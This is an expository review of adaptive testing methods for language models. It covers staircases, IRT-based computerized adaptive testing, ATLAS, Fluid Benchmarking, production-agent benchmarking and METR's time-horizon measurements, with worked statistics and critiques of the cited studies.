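In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an adaptive test for any system, including humans, animals and machines. The subject acts in a series of small artificial environments that return observations and rewards. The test adjusts the complexity of the environments to the subject's level, and the score reflects how well the subject does across them.

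This design bases difficulty on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. An environment that takes a longer program to describe counts as more complex. If this worked, testers would not need to calibrate difficulty on earlier test-takers. But a more complex environment is not necessarily harder for a particular system, and a staircase depends on how hard each environment is for that system.

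The test is also "anytime", meaning the tester can interrupt it at any point and get a score, which is more accurate the longer the test runs. That suits subjects whose speed nobody knows in advance. But a tester who stops when the score looks right would bias the result, so it would be sensible to set the time limit beforehand.

*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) used a prototype of a universal intelligence test to compare AI algorithms with humans. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concluded from the results that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". *AI Evaluation* (2014), a review, still held that a universal test has to be adaptive, but called these tests a first effort that had revealed some of the difficulties. Adapting the difficulty helps a tester reach the right level sooner, but it doesn't correct for items that measure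 the wrong thing.

### JudgeAgent

*JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) moved language models between three difficulty levels. An examiner program built on GPT-4.1 first gives the model a batch of three questions from an existing benchmark, then writes follow-up questions on related material for up to three rounds. Easy questions require a fact from a text, medium ones some inference, and hard ones complex reasoning.

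A correct answer earns 1 point if the question is easy, 1.5 if it is medium or has no difficulty label, and 2 if it is hard. The program divides the total points by the number of questions so far. The next round is easy if this average is 0.5 or less, hard if it is above 1, and medium otherwise.

Suppose a model solves all three unlabeled opening questions. Its average is 1.5, so the next round is hard. If the model fails all three questions in that round, the average drops to 0.75 and the following round is medium. Three more failures bring it to 0.5, and the last round is easy. A simple staircase would have stepped down after the first failure. JudgeAgent reacts more slowly because early answers still count toward the average, and the level becomes harder to change as the model answers more questions. Shi and colleagues designed it this way to keep the level stable.

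They didn't compare the resulting levels with a full battery. Instead, the examiner wrote suggestions based on each model's mistakes, and the model used them to answer the original questions again. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4.1's score rose from 85.0% to 92.4%, and the weaker GLM4-Flash's rose from 80.1% to 92.8%.

Little of the improvement came from adapting the difficulty. When the researchers switched off only that part, GLM4-Flash still reached 89.7% and GPT-4.1 91.9%. Adaptive difficulty therefore added about three percentage points for the weaker model and half a point for the stronger one. These gains show only that the suggestions were more helpful, not that the method found a model's floor or ceiling more accurately.

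Three levels may also be too few. Before receiving any suggestions, the model Qwen3 correctly answered 95% of the easy questions, 89% of the medium ones and 80% of the hard ones on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark with its own difficulty labels. The levels are in the right order for this model, but it meets an 80% floor even at the hardest level, so its ceiling must lie beyond the scale.

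### Running a true staircase on a model

Few published studies seem to run a true staircase on a language model, including models that also take images. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, borrowed from research on human vision but used fixed levels of contrast. They asked models whether they could see a pattern in a noisy image, using 160 contrast levels, 25 wordings of the question and ten images for each combination, or 40,000 answers for every fineness of pattern. They then fitted a curve to find the contrast at which the model said yes half the time.

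A staircase of 30 answers for each of the 25 wordings would take only 750 answers in total. It would reveal much less about the shape of the curve, but that may not matter to a tester who wants only the threshold. Using fewer wordings would be riskier, because Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that small changes in the question could change the answers considerably. A staircase with a single wording might give a precise threshold that holds only for that wording.

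A tester using this method on a language model would need a stock of different items at each level, because a model may give the same answer every time it sees a question. With one item per level, the staircase would then alternate between the hardest item the model solves and the next one up. The reversals would all agree, so the estimate would look very precise, but it would rest on two items. The engineers avoided this problem by using a new sample for every drop of the weight.

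Each item should also go into a fresh session, so that the model can't see the earlier ones and infer the rule. A larger practical problem is that the staircase is slow, like any test that picks one item at a time. If each task takes two hours, a 30-item staircase takes 60 hours, while 80 tasks run in parallel take two. The floor and ceiling staircases can run at the same time, but each still has to run its items one after another.

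## A medical question bank given adaptively to language models

Computerized adaptive testing needs a calibrated item bank, not just the ordered difficulty levels that a staircase uses. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Tianpeng Zheng and colleagues used such a bank from Chinese medical education. They gave it to 38 language models twice, once in full and once adaptively.

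The bank contains 2,815 multiple-choice items from a national test for medical undergraduates. More than 40,000 fourth- and fifth-year students supplied the answers used to calibrate the items. The items aren't public, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data. Zero on the scale is the average student's ability, and one unit is the standard deviation of the students' abilities.

The items are very similar in difficulty. Their difficulties range from −1.11 to 1.44, but the standard deviation is only 0.20, so most lie within 0.4 units of the average. Their discrimination averages 1.01, almost exactly the Rasch value of 1. Such a bank measures an average student well, but many of the models were much stronger than that.

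### How the program chooses items

The random first item costs little here, because almost any item in the bank is close to average.

After each answer, the program updates the ability estimate by a method called expected a posteriori (EAP). It starts from the same normal distribution of abilities as the five-item example at the beginning. For every possible ability θ, it multiplies the starting probability, g(θ), by L(θ), the probability that a system of that ability would have given exactly the answers recorded so far. The estimate is the average of all possible abilities, weighted by these products:

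estimate = ∫ θ L(θ) g(θ) dθ / ∫ L(θ) g(θ) dθ

The standard error is the standard deviation of the same weighted distribution. After one correct answer to a Rasch item of difficulty 0, the estimate is 0.41 and the standard error is 0.91. The five-item example used the most probable ability instead of the average and gave 0.40, so the choice of method makes little difference there.

The program then picks the unused item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate. Information depends on an item's discrimination as well as its difficulty, so the program sometimes passes over the item closest in difficulty. At an estimate of 0.41, an item with difficulty 0.41 and discrimination 1 gives 0.25 units of information. An item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.3 gives 0.39, so the program would choose the easier item.

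The program repeats these steps until the standard error falls to about 0.3. Zheng and colleagues asked each item separately and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. They therefore ran each item only once. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) covers how often to repeat items when the answers vary.

### Why the items should match the model's ability

The minimum of 45 Rasch items for a standard error of 0.3 assumes that every item's difficulty exactly matches the model's ability. If every item is two units too easy or too hard, each one's information falls from 0.25 to 0.105, and the tester needs 106 items.

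| Distance between items and ability | Success rate if the items are too easy | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 45 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 57 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 106 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 246 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 630 |

An item whose difficulty is one unit away from the model's ability still gives almost 80% of the maximum information, so a rough ability estimate is good enough for choosing items. Beyond two units, each further unit of mismatch more than doubles the length of the test.

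The real program needed fewer than 45 items for models near the middle of the bank. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an ability of 0.25 on the full bank, needed only 23. The starting assumption supplied one unit of information, and the program got about 0.4 units from each item by picking the most discriminating ones. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study with an ability of 2.25, needed 73.

### Results with simulated test-takers

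Before testing any real models, Zheng and colleagues simulated 3,600 test-takers, 100 at each of 36 ability levels from −3.5 to 3.5. They generated the answers from the two-parameter model, so they knew each test-taker's true ability. They tried a range of stopping rules, each with adaptive and with random choice of items, and measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error, a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large ones. The main results were:

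| Stopping rule | Items, adaptive choice | Items, random choice | Error, adaptive choice | Error, random choice | Correlation with true ability, adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full bank | 2,815 | 2,815 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.9995 |
| 500 items | 500 | 500 | 0.142 | – | – |
| 50 items | 50 | 50 | 0.398 | 0.506 | – |
| Standard error of 0.224 or less | 149 | – | – | – | – |
| Standard error of 0.316 or less | 58 | 89 | – | – | 0.988 |
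| Standard error of 0.5 or less | – | – | 0.723 | – | 0.96 |

The other adaptive tests used either fixed lengths of 100 to 300 items or standard-error limits of 0.387 and 0.447, and their errors ranged from 0.142 to 0.723.

With an error limit of 0.316, the adaptive test used 98% fewer items than the full bank. Most of that reduction came from accepting a larger error, because random selection under the same limit needed only 89 items, 97% fewer than the full bank. Adaptive selection cut the 89 by about a third. It could hardly have cut many more, because the items were so close in difficulty that choosing one over another made little difference.

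At the loosest limit, the program stopped once it calculated a standard error of 0.5, but the typical error was 0.723. Most of the gap comes from the starting assumption that the test-taker is probably average. A standard error of 0.5 corresponds to four units of information, and one of the four comes from this assumption. This pulls the estimate about a quarter of the way back to zero, so a test-taker with an ability of 3 gets an estimate of roughly 2.25. At a limit of 0.316, only one unit in ten comes from the assumption, so the pull is weaker.

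*Interactions Between Termination Criteria and Ability Estimators in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) reports a related problem in simulations of human tests, which tended to end too early when EAP was used with a standard-error stopping rule.

Zheng and colleagues chose the 0.316 limit as the best compromise, partly because its average bias was closer to zero than the full bank's. This is a poor reason. The simulated abilities were symmetrical around zero, so a test that overestimated weak test-takers and underestimated strong ones by the same amount would still have an average bias of zero.

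### Results with real models

The 38 models ranged from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to o1. On average, the adaptive test used 37 items per model instead of 2,815. The average number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, fell from 1.77 million to about 30,000, and the average time fell from 6.85 hours to 8.4 minutes.

The time saved depends on giving the full bank one item at a time. Zheng and colleagues seem to have done this, since GPT-4o took about 0.9 seconds per item in both tests. A tester who sent the full bank 50 items at a time would finish in about eight minutes too. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, lists longer running time as a drawback of adaptive tests. The adaptive test saves tokens however the tester schedules the items.

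The study's best-known cost figure, a fall from about $1,475 to under $5 per model, is a projection for Med-HALT, a medical benchmark with 59,254 items, rather than for this bank. The projection assumes that Med-HALT is already calibrated. At the same price per item, this bank's full 2,815 items would cost about $70 and an adaptive test of 37 items about $1.

The adaptive estimates agreed closely with those from the full bank, with a correlation of 0.988 and a typical difference of 0.150 units. Zheng and colleagues also simulated 100 random tests of the same length for each model and averaged the results. These averages typically differed from the full-bank estimates by 0.174 units. They underestimated the models' ability by 0.130 on average, compared with 0.033 for the adaptive test. A single random test would have done worse, because averaging 100 of them cancels out much of the random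 error.

These were new adaptive tests of each model. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covers far more models and several general benchmarks.

### A ranking that is too good

The adaptive test put all 38 models in the same order as the full bank, which is better than its precision can explain. On the full bank, 20 of the 37 neighbouring pairs of models are within 0.05 units of each other. Zheng and colleagues criticise random question selection for ranking o1 third, but o1 and Gemini Pro are separated by a single answer out of 2,815, which is too small a gap to be worth detecting.

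If two models are 0.05 units apart and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the adaptive test will put them in the right order about 55% of the time. The list contains 15 such pairs with no model in common. If the errors are independent, the chance of ordering all 15 pairs correctly is about one in 8,000. With the smaller errors that Zheng and colleagues measured, it is about one in 2,500.

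The errors may not be independent. Neighbouring models could have received many of the same items and made the same mistakes, which would help keep them in order. But nobody has tested this explanation, and other testers shouldn't expect a perfect ranking from 37 items.

Qwen2.5-3B's result is also puzzling. It answered 62.5% of its 24 adaptive items correctly but received an ability estimate of −0.24. That combination would require items with an average difficulty of about −0.7 or lower, and the bank should contain very few items that easy.

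### From standard error to reliability

Test designers often set the precision target as a reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers:

reliability = 1 − (standard error² / variance of abilities)

When abilities have a variance of one, a standard error of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.75, 0.3 gives 0.91, and 0.224 gives 0.95. Amagai, Kaat and colleagues (2025) use this conversion in *Customizing Computerized Adaptive Test Stopping Rules for Clinical Settings*. They consider a reliability of 0.91 adequate for the general population but possibly too low for tracking an individual patient.

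Reliability depends on the variance of the models' abilities as well as on the standard error. For the 38 models the variance is about 0.6, which lowers the reliability to 0.85. The ten strongest models have abilities between 1.73 and 2.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. That is smaller than the standard error, so the test can separate this group from the weaker models but can't reliably rank the ten. A developer choosing between two leading models would need far more items.

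Hu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a Computerized Adaptive Test for Separation Anxiety Disorder Among Adolescents*, found that tighter limits required more items but gave scores that correlated more strongly with those from the whole bank. They replayed an adaptive questionnaire on the answers of 1,014 Chinese adolescents to a bank of 68 items. A limit of 0.5 took 7.5 items on average and gave a correlation of 0.892. A limit of 0.4 took 10.9 items and gave 0.924, and a limit of 0.3 took 17.0 and gave 0.953. The questionnaire needed so few items partly because each has three to five possible answers, such as "never" to "always", and can provide more information than an item marked only right or wrong.

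### Four stopping rules

Besides fixed length and standard error, two stopping rules are common. A minimum-information rule ends the test when no unused item would give more than a set amount of information at the current ability estimate. A change-in-estimate rule ends it when the latest answer moves the estimate by less than a set amount.

The four rules behaved differently in simulations with 157 items from a school assessment. Many of these items allow partial credit, so the tests are shorter than they would be with items scored only as right or wrong.

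| Rule | Average number of items | Average standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 20 items | 20.0 | 0.29 |
| Standard error below 0.30 | 19.4 | 0.30 |
| Standard error below 0.35 | 14.0 | 0.34 |
| No unused item gives 0.42 units of information | 45.8 | 0.34 |
| No unused item gives 0.56 units of information | 15.9 | 0.51 |
| Estimate changes by less than 0.02 | 14.0 | 0.37 |
| Estimate changes by less than 0.05 | 9.0 | 0.46 |

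Minimum information did worst when it was the only stopping rule. It gave the longest tests to average test-takers, for whom the bank still had plenty of informative items, and very short ones to the strongest and weakest. Some tests ended after three or four items. Requiring at least nine items made the estimates much more accurate, but with the 0.42 threshold it lengthened the average test to 51 items.

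The change-in-estimate rule produced the shortest tests but tended to stop too soon. An estimate moves very little after a predictable result, such as a correct answer to an easy item, so a small change doesn't mean the estimate is accurate. A minimum of nine items helped here too. With the 0.02 threshold, it raised the average length from 14.0 to 16.3 items and reduced the standard error from 0.37 to 0.32.

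The standard-error rule gave the best balance of length and precision. A fixed length of 20 items was slightly more precise on average, but it gave average test-takers more items than they needed. *Interactions Between Termination Criteria and Ability Estimators in Computerized Adaptive Testing* reports simulations in which a fixed length of 35 items had the smallest errors with banks of 500 items, but a strict standard-error rule better balanced accuracy and length.

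For a language model, the best default is probably to stop at a target standard error or a maximum number of items, whichever comes first. The maximum limits the cost of the test, and the standard-error rule ends it once the ability estimate is precise enough. A minimum-information rule can also end the test when the remaining items would add too little precision to justify their cost.

### Models at the ends of the bank

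A standard-error rule gives the longest tests to the test-takers whom the bank suits least. Amagai and colleagues describe this in a sadness questionnaire from the NIH Toolbox, a set of American health tests. The bank has many items about severe sadness and few about mild sadness. Someone who is rarely sad soon uses up the few informative items, and the program continues with poorly matched ones until it reaches the 12-item maximum, so the healthiest people tend to get the longest tests.

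Amagai and colleagues tried ending the test when another item reduced the standard error by less than 0.01. Compared with an otherwise identical rule, this shortened the average sadness test from 6.9 items to 5.2. The share of results with a reliability below 0.85 barely changed, at about 36%, but the share with a reliability of at least 0.95 fell from 40% to 33%, so the rule also stopped some tests that could have become more precise.

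Some adaptive tests never reach their target standard error. *EuleApp©*, a test of early reading skills, has 177 items. With a standard-error limit of 0.447, half the tests needed no more than 21 items and 90% needed no more than 54, but the remaining 10% would have used the entire bank. The designers added a rule that ends these tests after the 60th item once the standard error has almost stopped changing.

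The medical bank shows the same pattern. The test used 23 items for models with abilities between 0.10 and 0.25, 29 for the weakest model, at −0.79, and 73 for o1. A much stronger model, with an ability of 6, would miss only about seven of the 2,815 items, and even the full bank would leave a standard error of about 0.36. The tester could reduce this error only by adding harder items.

The bank is even less suited to finding a ceiling. For items with a discrimination of about 1, o1's 80% floor is at a difficulty of about 0.9 and its 20% ceiling is at about 3.6. The hardest item in the bank has a difficulty of 1.44, and o1 should get items like it right about 69% of the time. By the same calculation, 34 of the 38 models have ceilings beyond the hardest item. The other four models' ceilings are doubtful too, because the sample item has five options, so a blind guess would be right 20% of the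 time.

The floors are closer to the bank's items, but they depend on the assumption that a model that answers hard items also answers easier ones. Zheng and colleagues warn that a language model may answer complex medical items correctly and still lack basic knowledge that matters for patient safety. They suggest adding a compulsory set of safety and fundamental items, some of which a model would have to pass regardless of its ability estimate.

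## Short adaptive tests against full benchmarks: ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking

The medical bank covers a single subject, and its item difficulties come from human students. General benchmarks for language models cover common sense, mathematics or science, and researchers can calibrate them on the recorded answers of earlier models. An adaptive test calibrated this way may need only a few dozen items instead of the full benchmark's hundreds or thousands. How well it replaces the benchmark depends on which result the tester needs.

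A short test can be designed to rank models in the same order as the full benchmark, to give each model the same ability estimate, or to predict the percentage of the benchmark's items each model would get right. A test that scored every model five points too low would still rank them correctly, while a test accurate to within half a point could reverse two models that are a tenth of a point apart.

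### The same ability estimate

ATLAS, an adaptive test by Li and colleagues, covers five benchmarks and uses answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, WinoGrande whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA whether it repeats common falsehoods. GSM8K consists of mathematics word problems and ARC of science questions.

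For HellaSwag, Li and colleagues calibrated 5,600 items on 3,467 models and replayed the adaptive test on 386 others. They had first removed items that more than 95% of models solved, because these hardly distinguish between models. A tester looking for a capability floor might want to keep some of these easy items.

ATLAS uses the three-parameter model, which allows for guessing. It starts with an item of average difficulty, then picks each later item at random from the five most informative, so that models don't all get the same items. It gives between 30 and 500 items and stops once the standard error falls to a chosen limit.

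With a limit of 0.1, ATLAS used 41 HellaSwag items on average. Its ability estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. The comparison with two fixed selections from an earlier project, MetaBench, is hard to rely on because the results changed between versions of the ATLAS paper. The first version gave average differences of 0.164 and 0.238 for these selections, and a later version gave 0.514 and 1.570.

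If the standard error really was 0.1, the average difference should have been about 0.08, half of what Li and colleagues found. Much of the excess arose because they used one estimation method for the short test and another for the full bank. When they used expected a posteriori estimation for both, the HellaSwag difference fell to 0.087. The GSM8K difference fell only from 0.150 to 0.138, so the calculated standard error there was probably too small.

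A standard error of 0.1 requires 100 units of information. ATLAS reaches that with 41 items, or about 2.4 units per item. This is almost ten times the Rasch maximum, so it must be selecting items with an estimated discrimination of three or more. The result also depends on the IRT model. On WinoGrande, leaving out the guessing parameter lengthened the test from 70 items to 198 and reduced the average difference from 0.155 to 0.121, although the limit was 0.1 both times.

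Small banks leave little room to shorten the test. Li and colleagues also tried each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, as a separate bank. With the 0.1 limit, every model had to answer all 77 items in college chemistry. Relaxing the limit to 0.3 cut the test to 18 items and raised the average difference from 0.029 to 0.116.

### The same score

The percentage of correct answers on an adaptive test can't stand in for the benchmark score, so Li and colleagues predict the score from the ability estimate:

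predicted score = (correct answers on items given + sum of predicted chances on all other items) / number of items in the bank

With 41 of 5,600 items given, more than 99% of the items in this calculation are predictions. The results at the 0.1 limit were:

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items in ATLAS test | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Score error, ATLAS | Score error, 100 random items |
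|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Compared with a test of 100 random items, ATLAS estimated ability more accurately on four benchmarks and equally well on GSM8K, using fewer items each time. But its score predictions were less accurate on three of the five. ATLAS's shorter test doesn't explain its larger score error on GSM8K, since 70 random items should have an error of only about 3.1 points.

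Li and colleagues also report an efficiency index, which multiplies a test's error by its length, both relative to a test of 100 random items, so a lower index is better. ATLAS does well on this index, but almost any short test would. A test of 25 random items has about twice the error of the 100-item test and a quarter of the length, so its index would be about 0.5, compared with 1 for the longer test, even though both choose their items at random.

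### Where a fixed subset did as well

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an AI agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its developers check new versions on a benchmark of 519 questions, which takes about three hours. The study took 574 runs recorded over 52 days, used the first half for calibration, and replayed several shorter tests on the second.

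One of these was a fixed subset. To choose 100 questions, they sorted the benchmark by difficulty, divided it into 100 groups of nearly equal size and took the middle question from each. They compared it with random questions and with an adaptive test based on the Rasch model. The average errors in the predicted pass rate, in percentage points, were:

| Questions run | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive (Rasch) |
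|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 150 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

With 50 questions, the adaptive test was less accurate than a random sample. The program has to extrapolate from questions near the agent's level to all the others, which is inaccurate if the agent's results don't follow the Rasch curve. The fixed subset includes questions of every difficulty, so it depends less on the curve. From 200 questions on, the adaptive test had the smaller error, but 200 questions is almost 40% of the benchmark.

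An adaptive test that modeled each version of the agent as having several abilities, instead of one, did much better. It chose questions to reduce the uncertainty across all of those abilities. Its error was 1.97 points with 100 questions and 1.03 with 200, smaller than the fixed subset's at both lengths. This suggests that assuming a single ability caused much of the earlier adaptive test's error.

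She and Lin nevertheless put the fixed subset into use. Their system runs questions in parallel, which an adaptive test would prevent, and developers can see which questions a new version has started to fail. At 200 questions, they gave up about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, which seems a reasonable trade for a team that tests an agent every day.

### The same ranking

She and Lin also tried reusing old results. If a question had nearly always passed or nearly always failed during the previous week, they copied the usual result instead of running it. When this method ran about 20% of the questions, its average error was 7.4 points, compared with 2.9 for a random sample of similar size. But its rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the random sample. Copying old results can shift many versions' scores in the same direction, which doesn't change their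 order.

Balkır and colleagues aim only at the ranking. Their method, whose stopping rule and overall savings came up earlier, extends IRT to tasks such as summarising and translation, where a score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They keep the Rasch curve but use it to predict the expected score, μ, instead of the chance of success. Actual scores scatter around μ with a variance of k × μ × (1 − μ), where *k* measures how noisy the scoring is:

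information = μ × (1 − μ) / k

When *k* is 1, this is the ordinary Rasch formula. In eight of the nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, *k* was below 0.5, so a well-matched item gave more than twice as much information as a right-or-wrong one.

They calibrated on 17 models and ranked four others at a time. Four models form six pairs, and a rank correlation of 0.75 means that the method ordered about 5.3 of the six correctly on average. Using random items at the same cost would give about 4.9. The advantage is modest, but the method also marks which orderings have high confidence, and 99% of those were right. For one task, summarising government reports, they dropped a scoring method because all the models' scores fell within 0.02 of each other, so the full benchmark didn't establish a ranking for a short test to reproduce.

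The full benchmark may also produce more than one ranking of the same systems. In the Rasch model, two systems that answer the same number of items correctly always get the same ability estimate. The model in ATLAS gives more weight to discriminating items. Two systems that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one answered more of the hard, discriminating items correctly. On ARC, two systems with scores of 71.3% and 71.4% ranked 270th and 2,612th by ability, out of about 4,000. A tester who promises the same ranking as the full benchmark therefore needs to say whether that ranking is by score or by ability.

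### Whether the full benchmark is the right standard

Li and colleagues argue that ranking models by ability is better than ranking them by score. They split each benchmark in half at random and ranked the models on each half separately. On WinoGrande, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.981 by ability and 0.943 by score. Ability rankings also agreed better across related tests. Between GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics, the correlation was 0.738 by ability and 0.504 by score. This is good evidence for scoring by IRT, but it isn't evidence for short tests, because a tester can also calculate abilities from answers to the full benchmark.

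Some of the disagreement comes from bad items. Li and colleagues found that 3–6% of the items in the five benchmarks had negative discrimination, which they attribute to errors in the answer keys. A trick question that misleads better-informed models would also have negative discrimination, so someone has to read the items to tell which are trick questions and which have wrong answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites evidence that MMLU has enough wrong labels to change the ranking of language models.

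Even an adaptive test that works well will give different results from the full benchmark if it avoids such items. *Are We Testing Too Much?* distinguishes between compressing a benchmark, which means reproducing its results with fewer items, and repairing it, which means changing the results because the old ones were wrong. A repaired benchmark needs its own validation, since agreement with the old one no longer shows that its results are right.

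*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, describes a method that, like ATLAS, calibrates items on earlier models' results and gives each model the most informative ones. Hofmann and colleagues judge the method by how well its results predict a model's performance on other tests of the same skill and how much they vary from one stage of training to the next, rather than by agreement with the full benchmark. On MMLU, it did better on both measures than ordinary testing with fifty times as many items.

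Fluid Benchmarking attributes its better predictions to IRT scoring and its steadier results to adaptive item choice. Steadier results help developers who test a model every few hours during training tell whether a drop in its score is real. Adaptive choice also gave models far fewer low-quality items.

### What a replay leaves out

ATLAS, the ranking method and the production-agent tests all replayed recorded answers, so each short test shared its answers with the full benchmark. If a model solved an item by luck, that success counts in both results and makes them agree more closely than results from two separate tests would.

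This could matter a good deal for the production agent. If it had a 50% chance of passing each of a third of the 519 questions and always got the same result on the rest, its full-benchmark score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, more than the 1.03-point error of the best 200-question adaptive test. For about half the questions in She and Lin's records, the result differed from the usual one in more than 10% of the previous week's runs, though some of this variation reflects real changes to the agent. A tester could measure this variation by running the full benchmark twice and comparing the scores before judging any shorter test.

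A replay can cover new kinds of model only if the records include them. Li and colleagues ran two such tests on ARC. In the first, they left all 321 models of the Mixtral family out of the calibration and then tested them. The average ability error was 0.091, compared with 0.084 for an ordinary random split. In the second, they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, and the average ability error was 0.126. The average score error was 4.4 points in both tests, compared with 3.2 for the random split.

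So the calibration transferred fairly well across model families and less well across dates. Neither experiment tested a model far stronger than any used for calibration. *Are We Testing Too Much?* reports that methods based on earlier models' answers may lose some of their advantage when new models are much better, and that random sampling can then be competitive.

### Whether AI models are suitable for calibration

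Benchmarks typically have far more items and far fewer test-takers than human tests, which often have a few hundred items and thousands of test-takers. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines whether IRT still works under these conditions. Standard IRT tools also usually assume that abilities are normally distributed, but the abilities of a group of models may be skewed or clustered, for example when the group has many small models and a few very large ones.

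They simulated answers from the item difficulties and model abilities of six popular benchmarks, so they knew the true values. They then tried to recover these values with four estimation tools, under three IRT models and 18,000 combinations of conditions. Classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster tools could handle the size, but their estimates of item properties and rankings of models could be unreliable when there were few models or the models' abilities weren't normally distributed.

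Testing more models gives a more precise estimate of an item's difficulty. If 80% of 17 independent models solve an item, its estimated difficulty has a standard error of about 0.6. With 3,467 models, the standard error is about 0.04. But variants of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a leaderboard full of them provides less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

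Adaptive item selection can make the problem worse. Among thousands of items, some will look more discriminating than they are by chance. A program that selects the most informative items will pick these first, and the standard error it calculates will be too small. ATLAS is vulnerable to this error because it depends on items with very high estimated discrimination.

Jiang and colleagues still accept IRT if testers have enough models and run diagnostic checks. Li and colleagues partly meet these conditions. They had thousands of models for each benchmark, and they avoided the computing problem by calibrating HellaSwag in 50 separate groups of items, then using the models' results to put all the groups on one scale. They also checked the IRT model's fit with an index on which they count values below 0.05 as good. HellaSwag (0.048) and GSM8K (0.044) met that threshold, but the other three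 benchmarks, with values from 0.057 to 0.069, did not.

Another solution is to estimate fewer parameters. Balkır and colleagues had only 17 calibration models, but they estimated just one difficulty per item and one noise level for the whole dataset. The fixed subset from She and Lin needs little more than a rough ranking of questions by difficulty. Its error with 200 questions was 1.41 points when they calibrated it on 14 runs from a single day, compared with 1.40 when they used 287 runs from four weeks. On five other families of agent, the subset had an error of 1.47 points without recalibration, compared with 1.86 for random questions. These results don't extend to their adaptive tests, which they didn't try on other agents.

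Sang Truong and colleagues, whose adaptive procedure She and Lin borrowed, also trained a model to predict a question's difficulty from its wording. This would let a tester add new items without first giving them to dozens of models. But the predictor is trained on earlier models' results, so it could be wrong about a new model that gets different questions wrong. It also can't be expected to detect a wrong answer key. A new item's predicted difficulty is probably best used as a starting value and corrected as models answer the item.

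### When each model sees different items

On HellaSwag, pairs of models shared an average of about 11% of their items, or four or five out of 41. Li and colleagues count this low overlap as an advantage, because a developer can't easily train a model on a test whose items keep changing. But it also makes models harder to compare. An error in an item's estimated difficulty shifts the scores of all models that answer it by a similar amount, so it largely cancels out when comparing two of them, but not when only one of the two models answered the item.

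Adaptive testing also makes results harder to explain. A developer whose new version gets a lower ability estimate will want to see which items the old version solved and the new one failed, but the two versions may have attempted only a handful of the same items. *Are We Testing Too Much?* recommends keeping a complete log of the items each model saw. A tester could also give every model the same 20 or 30 items and choose the rest adaptively, which would make the test somewhat longer but allow a direct comparison.

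## Models beyond the hardest items: METR's time horizons and Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

When a model solves nearly every item in a bank, testers can extrapolate beyond the hardest items or add new ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has done both with a set of tasks graded by how long people take to complete them. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method from May 2026, automatically generates new items when a model's ability falls outside the bank's range.

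### Grading tasks by human time

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original suite of 170 tasks. Picking out the shell script from four files takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

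METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and measures the difficulty of each of these tasks by the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow attempt affects a geometric mean less than it would an ordinary average.

The test isn't adaptive. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the staff first use a small, separate set of tasks to choose the tools and settings that suit a model. They then run every task in the main suite six times, within a limit on time and tokens, regardless of how the model did on other tasks. Afterwards they fit a logistic curve to the results:

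log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the time a human takes to do the task. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. This is close to the two-parameter IRT model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, except that the discrimination parameter varies by the model being tested instead of by item.

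A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which *p* is one half. The left side of the formula is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, and models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

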